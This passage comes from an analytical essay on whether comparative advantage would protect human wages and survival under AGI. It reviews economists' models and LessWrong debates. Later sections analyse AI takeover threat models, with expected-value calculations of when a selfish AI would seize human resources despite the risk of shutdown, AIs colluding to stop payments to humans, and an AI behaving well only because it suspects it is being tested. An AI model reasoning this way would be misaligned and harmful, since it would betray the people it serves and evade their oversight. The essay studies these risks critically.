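With the paper's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5 after full automation, a collapse of nearly two-thirds that doesn't necessarily mean starvation. Smith, who added a note on the model to his article, reads it as a large but partial collapse that never makes people obsolete. Trammell objects that theory doesn't determine where wages would settle, and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for how the paper reached a low figure.

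The outlook for wages is worse if production needs a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. If that resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Automated research has the opposite effect, because faster technological progress raises everyone's productivity. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects in one model, so they leave open which would be larger.

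They also argue that the shortage of compute Smith relies on is temporary, though it may last a long time. Just after AI learns to do a new set of tasks, chips are scarce and earn as much as the workers they could replace. Investors respond by building more chips, and wages fall until people have left those tasks. Wages then recover, and the return on chips drops to that on any other capital.

In Pascual Restrepo's earlier work with Acemoglu, new tasks kept people in demand. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) assumes instead that compute can do any task and that its supply keeps growing. A worker's wage then can't exceed the price of the compute needed to do the same work. This is a more general form of the ceiling described above. Smith expects the opportunity cost of AI to rise without limit, but in Restrepo's basic model the price of compute settles at a constant level. Wages therefore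 stop growing while the economy continues to expand, and labour's share of income approaches zero. If AI also does scientific research, technology can keep raising the value of compute in the model, and wages with it.

Restrepo argues that AI would end up doing some of every essential task, whereas Ricardo's example might suggest that AI and people would divide the tasks between them. The supply of AI grows while the supply of people doesn't, so any essential task left entirely to people would hold back the whole economy. People may keep inessential work such as hospitality or crafts, but only where wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

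He nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A group of workers could always withdraw and produce as they did before, an outside option like Sylvania's, so workers as a whole must earn at least that much. The group loses this option if competition from the AI economy makes the land and energy it needs too expensive to afford. The proof also covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose badly.

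Restrepo's figures somewhat support the idea that compute will stay scarce for a while. He estimates that the world's computers can perform at most 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the computers together would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. But replacing a worker doesn't require imitating a whole brain. Korinek and Suh note that a computer can do a piece of arithmetic in one operation when a brain may need the equivalent of billions.

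Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, asks when humans become horses. In his model, workers and AI solve problems, and income goes to whatever is in short supply. If compute is scarce, people earn money by saving compute. If compute is plentiful but every problem still needs a person, perhaps to take legal responsibility, income goes to labour. He gives the example of radiologists, whose pay was at a record high in 2025 although AI had beaten them on some tests as early as 2017. People who know less than the AI lose their jobs only if the AI can work alone and there is more compute than problems to use it on.

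Even then, entrepreneurs could create more work by turning vague needs into well-defined problems. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of solving a problem worth $1. If preparing the problem costs $0.30, the compute used to solve it can earn an expected $0.60. Firms keep preparing problems until compute is scarce again, and human time regains some value. If preparation costs $0.90 or more, firms stop. Garicano concludes that people end up like horses only if AI is autonomous, compute exceeds the available problems, and new problems are too expensive to prepare.

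Those are conditions for human work to become worthless. The horses' work still had some value, but less than the cost of keeping them. Garicano shows that wages stay above zero when compute has a price, but he doesn't compare them with the cost of living.

In a more recent model, from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the people whom AI replaces all move into building AI once it is productive enough. This gives them work only as long as building AI still takes human labour, and AGI could presumably do that work as well.

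### The argument in 2026

People still use comparative advantage to reassure workers. *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job* quotes a 2026 essay in which David Oks argues that it makes sense to keep people in the process as long as people and AI together produce more than AI alone, even if AI is better at every step. He observes that software engineers working with AI still outperform AI alone, partly because somebody has to tell it what the customer wants, and that job postings for software engineers have increased.

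Oks's test shows whether a person adds anything to what the AI would produce alone, but an employer also considers what the person costs. If a worker adds $5 a day, the worker and AI together pass the test, but the worker can't live on the wage.

Both sides expect people to have work as long as they outperform AI at some tasks, so current employment figures can't settle the dispute while that remains true. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise before they collapse, so a year of rising wages is compatible with either outcome. A moderate fall in pay wouldn't prove the pessimists right either. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages for cognitive work in 2030 are 11.5% below what they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would.

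## The dispute over survival since September 2024

Noah Smith and most of the economists who argue about wages assume that people keep what they own. If they do, the worst a machine can do is undercut them. Without that assumption, a much stronger party can also take what people have, and whether it prefers to trade depends on which option brings in more. Sherrinford (2024) took up this issue in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply posted on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, within about a week of his September 2024 post. Sherrinford agrees with Yudkowsky's conclusion but argues that Ricardo's law doesn't apply to horses at all.

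Horses never agreed to work for their owners, and they couldn't leave. Under the law of comparative advantage, both sides gain from trade compared with being left alone, so that conclusion applies only to parties who own themselves and can refuse to trade.

In Ricardo's example, England needs 100 hours to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. If each country makes one unit of both, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England makes both units of cloth and Portugal both units of wine, they work 200 and 160 hours, so England saves 20 hours and Portugal 10. Sherrinford imagines that a dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator would still set the Portuguese to making wine, because that saves 30 hours in total. But the dictator decides who benefits from the saving, and a Portuguese worker who refuses may die for it.

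Ricardo's arithmetic for dividing up work therefore applies to slaves and horses as well as to free traders, which is why the last farm horses ended up doing light work on small plots. But his conclusion that everyone gains holds only for those who can refuse the arrangement.

This makes the horses weaker evidence about wages than Yudkowsky's glue-factory line suggests. A farm horse that owned the three acres that fed it could have lost every job to a tractor and gone on eating. Some people own land or savings, so a fall in wages alone wouldn't kill them. This objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's warning about superintelligence, though, because owning land doesn't help if a stronger neighbour wants it and nobody will stop them from taking it.

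Sherrinford also corrects the example of the Native Americans. Ricardo's model does imply that Europeans could get richer by trading peacefully than by staying at home. It just doesn't imply that trading would make them richer than taking the land, and conquerors have sometimes taken the land and the labour too. The same goes for Earth's sunlight. Even if people could somehow make more of it than a superintelligence could, the superintelligence might force them to. Being productive might then keep people alive without keeping them free. (When a commenter objected that people would never be that productive, Sherrinford agreed that a superintelligence probably wouldn't want their forced labour either.)

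### When taking pays

A selfish party takes what others have instead of trading for it when it gains more that way, even after subtracting what it loses in a fight. The LessWrong post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video.

Trade benefits both sides, as Ricardo would predict. The person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, which would have taken the person 20,000 joules to make. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20 joules. But the AI could also have used the person's 10,000 joules to make 500 videos.

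Suppose the person can make a hundred videos a day, and the world will last only one day. The post's conclusion that the AI would try to seize the person's energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success is too extreme. The person uses a million joules to make the hundred videos. The AI could make 50,000 videos with that energy, so a one in 50,000 chance of seizing it is worth one video on average. Buying the hundred videos from the person saves the AI 1,000 joules, enough to make 50 more. If a failed attempt means losing the day's trade, the AI needs at least a one in 1,000 chance of success to justify trying.

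It needs far better odds if it also stands to lose what it already has. Let *E* be the AI's own daily energy in joules, and suppose that people would shut it down after a failed attempt. If it cares only about the average amount of energy it ends up with, it will try when its chance of success *p* satisfies

*p* > (*E* + 1,000) / (*E* + 1,000,000).

| What a failed attempt costs the AI | Chance of success it needs |
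|---|---|
| One video | 1 in 50,000 |
| The day's trade | 1 in 1,000 |
| The trade and 1 million joules of its own | About 1 in 2 |
| The trade and 9 million joules of its own | About 9 in 10 |

The post adds that the AI would rebel at even worse odds if the world lasted longer. That doesn't follow if failure ends the trade for good, since a longer future increases the gain from success and the loss from failure by the same factor. Greater efficiency, however, would make the AI accept worse odds. An AI ten times better at both jobs would save only 100 joules a day by trading, so a one in ten thousand chance of success would be enough for it to rebel.

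The corrected numbers support the post's main point, that trade adds almost no security where people have no other protection. In the last row of the table, the AI holds back because it might lose 9 million joules, and the 1,000 joules it gains from trade hardly affect its decision. An AI that was sure of winning would risk no loss, so the gains from trade would have to outweigh the whole million joules to hold it back.

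### Krier, Lermen and a story about chess

In November 2025 Seb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, published a small web tool that demonstrates comparative advantage between people and AI. Charles Dillon, in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, explains that the tool shows total output is highest if people do some of the work, even when the AIs are much better at everything. This part of Ricardo's law would still hold if Portugal had been conquered.

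Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, criticized the tool on LessWrong. He thought the argument proved far too much, since it seemed to guarantee the safety of any weak group that meets a strong one. He also objected that the tool divides work between ten people and ten AIs, although a company that wants more AIs can run more copies. And it gives people jobs such as making furniture and offering each other therapy, which are of no use to an AI, so it would have no reason to trade for them. People could still trade chairs for therapy among themselves, but only if they kept the land and energy they need to live, and Lermen expected AIs to buy or take those. He doubted that an AI filling the planet with data centres and power stations would even keep the air breathable.

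Krier claimed less than Lermen first attributed to him. According to Dillon, Krier had already acknowledged under his original post that comparative advantage isn't enough for people to flourish and that other mechanisms are also needed. After Krier commented on Lermen's post to clarify his view, Lermen conceded that part of the post was a bit unfair to him but maintained that other people do claim comparative advantage makes everything fine. When a commenter pointed out that Krier's announcement was about AGI, Lermen replied that the tool also had a section on superintelligence. The two men were mostly addressing different questions, since Krier's tool is about whether people would have useful work to do, while most of Lermen's objections are about whether anyone would leave them the means to live.

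That month, Yudkowsky published *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a long story on the same theme. Mr. Humman, a mediocre amateur chess player, loses to an International Master and then proposes that they play as a team. He claims that Ricardo's law proves the master would play better with his help, and a young woman called Tessa explains why it doesn't.

In her example, one country makes a sausage in two minutes and a bun in one, while a poorer country needs an hour for a sausage and two hours for a bun. If the richer country swaps a bun for a sausage, it saves a minute, so it will stop trading if shipping and inspecting each sausage takes longer than that. Humman is like a supplier on Mars, because the master could answer a chess question himself in less time than it would take to explain it to Humman, and he'd have to check Humman's answer anyway.

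In the 2024 post, the danger was that a superintelligence would buy for less elsewhere or take what it wanted. This argument adds that the gains from trade vanish even if it respects everybody's property. In the cat video example, the AI saves 10 joules on each video it buys, so it would stop buying if telling the person what to film took 11 joules.

Chess favors this argument because the work is all thinking, and the master thinks better. Checking a finished chair or a crate of vegetables is much easier than checking a line of play, and a superintelligence could leave the negotiating to a simple program that needs little compute. The effort of dealing with people would therefore probably end trade in ideas long before trade in objects. For physical work, Tessa argues separately that a superintelligence could design better bodies and machines. At the end of the story, two mosquito-sized robots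 kill her and Humman in the middle of their argument, which illustrates Yudkowsky's forecast but adds no evidence for it.

### Trade and conquest in North America

Lermen wrote that "we" didn't trade much with Native Americans. A commenter called this wildly mistaken and listed the fur trade, the deerskin trade, colonists' purchases of large tracts of land, and the use of wampum (Native shell beads) as legal currency in Massachusetts. Lermen replied that the trade was still very small compared with the theft. He later added to his post that deals were often imposed and deceptive.

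Both are right about the history, which fits the trade-or-take condition better than either summary. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes the Great Lakes region between 1650 and 1815. French colonists and Algonquian-speaking peoples traded furs there, married each other and fought as allies. They put up with one another's customs largely because neither side could get its way by force. The British and later the Americans had to make similar accommodations while Native nations remained dangerous enemies or useful allies. After the War of 1812, the Americans no longer feared them as enemies or needed them as allies, and began to dictate terms.

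Native hunters were still as good at hunting as before. The main changes were that their land had become easier to take and that more settlers wanted it. A long record of profitable trade gave the hunters little protection once settlers could easily use force. For people hoping to trade with AI, this is a worse precedent than one without any trade, because decades of good business with AI systems wouldn't show that the arrangement was stable.

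The history also includes a long period in which trade with a richer and better-armed society worked because the weaker side could still do serious damage. People will be in the same position as that weaker side for as long as AI depends on them to run power stations and chip factories.

In Yudkowsky's story, Tessa makes the bleaker comparison, in which modern Russia finds a portal to a parallel Earth where only hunter-gatherers live in Eurasia. Russia could make money faster by pushing them off the land than by trading with them, so she concludes that it would spare them only if it cared about something besides wealth. Her conclusion holds if the hunter-gatherers can't fight back and no other country would punish Russia for attacking them, and the example is set up so that both are true.

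### Ants and mosquitoes

People who expect a superintelligence to ignore or kill humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, listed 19 valuable things that ants could do for people if the two could talk, including surveillance and spying. She argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them, not because people are much more powerful. AIs can talk to people, so the comparison doesn't show that AIs would refuse to trade with humans.

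Lermen found this weak because, even with a shared language, an ant couldn't understand a question about whether a country is building new submarines or learn a job it had never done before. He thinks people might be equally unable to grasp what a superintelligence wanted from them. His objection works against the spying example but less well against cleaning up crumbs, which ants already do unasked.

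Tessa gives a better answer, which grants most of what Grace says. If ants could talk and were reliable employees, people would probably find work for them. But she says in the story that this is only because nobody can yet design a better ant that works for free. A superintelligence might well be able to build better humans, or machines that do whatever it would have hired humans for. Talking makes trade possible, but whether the trade lasts depends on how much it would cost to replace the worker.

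Another commenter under Lermen's post used mosquitoes as an example. People could supply mosquitoes with stored blood if the insects agreed never to bite anyone again. The mosquitoes would get a reliable meal, people would be rid of several tropical diseases, and the only obstacle is that mosquitoes can't make agreements. Someone replied that people may soon be able to wipe mosquitoes out, and might do so even if a deal were possible. The commenter answered that extermination would be very difficult and bad for the environment, while cattle or pigs could provide the blood fairly cheaply. Better technology should make both options cheaper, so the commenter saw no reason to assume that extermination would be the preferred one.

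The comparison leaves out that extermination is paid for once, while the blood is lost every year. Paying *b* a year forever is equivalent to paying *b*/*r* today, where *r* is the annual interest rate. If the blood costs $1 million a year and the rate is 5%, killing the mosquitoes is cheaper whenever it costs less than $20 million. Someone patient enough to use a rate of 0.1% would spend up to $1 billion. The critic made the same point about AI without the formula, saying that an AI would have to remove people only once and would then have their land and energy more or less forever. A superintelligence that plans over millions of years would therefore have a strong financial reason to eliminate any recurring cost, even if that required an expensive fight.

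### Law and the cost of a fight

Several people think AIs would spare humans even if they didn't care about them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2024 post noted that workers earn far more than $77 from billionaires, and that some countries with no army go unconquered. The usual explanation in social science is that both sides lose more from war than from compromise. Unlike animals, AIs will start out inside a system of law and property and will be able to sign contracts, so they could simply get rich under the existing rules.

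The economist Robin Hanson, whose model of wages Yudkowsky deferred to in 2013, has argued since 2009 that people should worry less about whether robots share human values than about whether robots and humans live under the same laws. He reasons that robots would need those laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing humans would weaken the rules that protect the robots' own property.

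Hanson's argument works only if there are many AIs that fear one another and would find it hard to drop humans from the law without putting the rest of it at risk. Human societies have often excluded some people from the law while keeping it intact for everyone else. European settlers, for example, kept strong property rights among themselves while taking land from people outside the system. One reply to the commenter made a similar point about AIs. If they produce everything and humans live on dividends and taxes, the AIs would all gain from ending the payments and would only have to agree on how. That might be difficult for rivals, but superintelligences should be good at negotiating.

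*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives several reasons why strong countries mostly leave weak ones alone. Much of a country's wealth is in its people and infrastructure, which are hard to take over intact. War damages the attacker, governments dislike risk, and it would be very hard to persuade the American public to support invading Britain even if it were profitable. Few of these reasons would restrain a superintelligence that had no public to persuade and could build better infrastructure from scratch. The main exception is the damage it might suffer.

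The commenters disagreed most sharply about that damage. Yudkowsky's defenders cited his scenario in which microscopic machines kill everyone before anyone knows there is a war, so that taking would do almost no damage. The commenter doubted that the damage would be close to zero and wanted an argument for it. If a takeover would be slow and might fail, an AI that already has a lot to lose has good reason to wait, though perhaps only until its odds improve.

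### Would a little concern be enough?

The strongest objection in the comments on the 2024 post, unrelated to trade, is that Earth receives so little of the Sun's output that a superintelligence would only have to care about people very slightly to leave that sunlight alone. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had argued earlier that AIs might care that much, and Carl Shulman, who also writes about the future of AI, agreed with him almost entirely. Commenters complained that Yudkowsky had instead answered an argument that was easier to refute.

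Commenters also used Yudkowsky's billionaire example against him. One estimated that Bernard Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in the comparison. Another thought the example misdescribed the request, because people would be asking to keep something they already have. In this commenter's version, Arnault takes over your company, which was earning $77 a year, and builds it into one that earns $170 billion. You ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve, and the commenter thought a real person would probably agree.

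Yudkowsky correctly answers that Arnault's wishes matter far more than his wealth, but in doing so he concedes that a superintelligence with the right kind of concern would give up little by sparing Earth. Christiano's argument is about whether a superintelligence would have that concern, so Yudkowsky's post doesn't refute it.

Other commenters doubted that slight concern would be enough. Arnault donates to causes he chose, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and a slightly generous AI might have countless other causes to help, including earlier AI models. The reply was that humans are hardly a random cause, since they built the AI. Keeping humans alive could also take more resources than the sunlight alone. A shell around the Sun would give off waste heat, some of it towards Earth, so the AI would have to shield the planet as well as leave a hole for sunlight. And if the AI had already started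 taking Earth apart, supplying air and food would take a lot of resources, and an AI willing to use only a few resources on human survival wouldn't supply them.

Some commenters suggested that a superintelligence might spare humans out of prudence, even if it didn't care about them. It might suspect that it was in a simulation, where someone was testing how it treated its makers. If failing the test would mean losing everything, a one in two billion chance of being tested would be enough to justify leaving Earth its sunlight. But the superintelligence would also have to consider testers who reward the opposite, and it isn't obvious why testers who reward kindness would be more likely.

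An AI's slight concern for humans could also take a form nobody would want. If training can leave an AI with a faint wish to protect weak creatures, it might equally leave a faint wish to dominate them, or to keep something that only resembles a human life. One commenter said that, from a purely selfish point of view, being killed might be better than whatever an AI with such mixed wishes would do.
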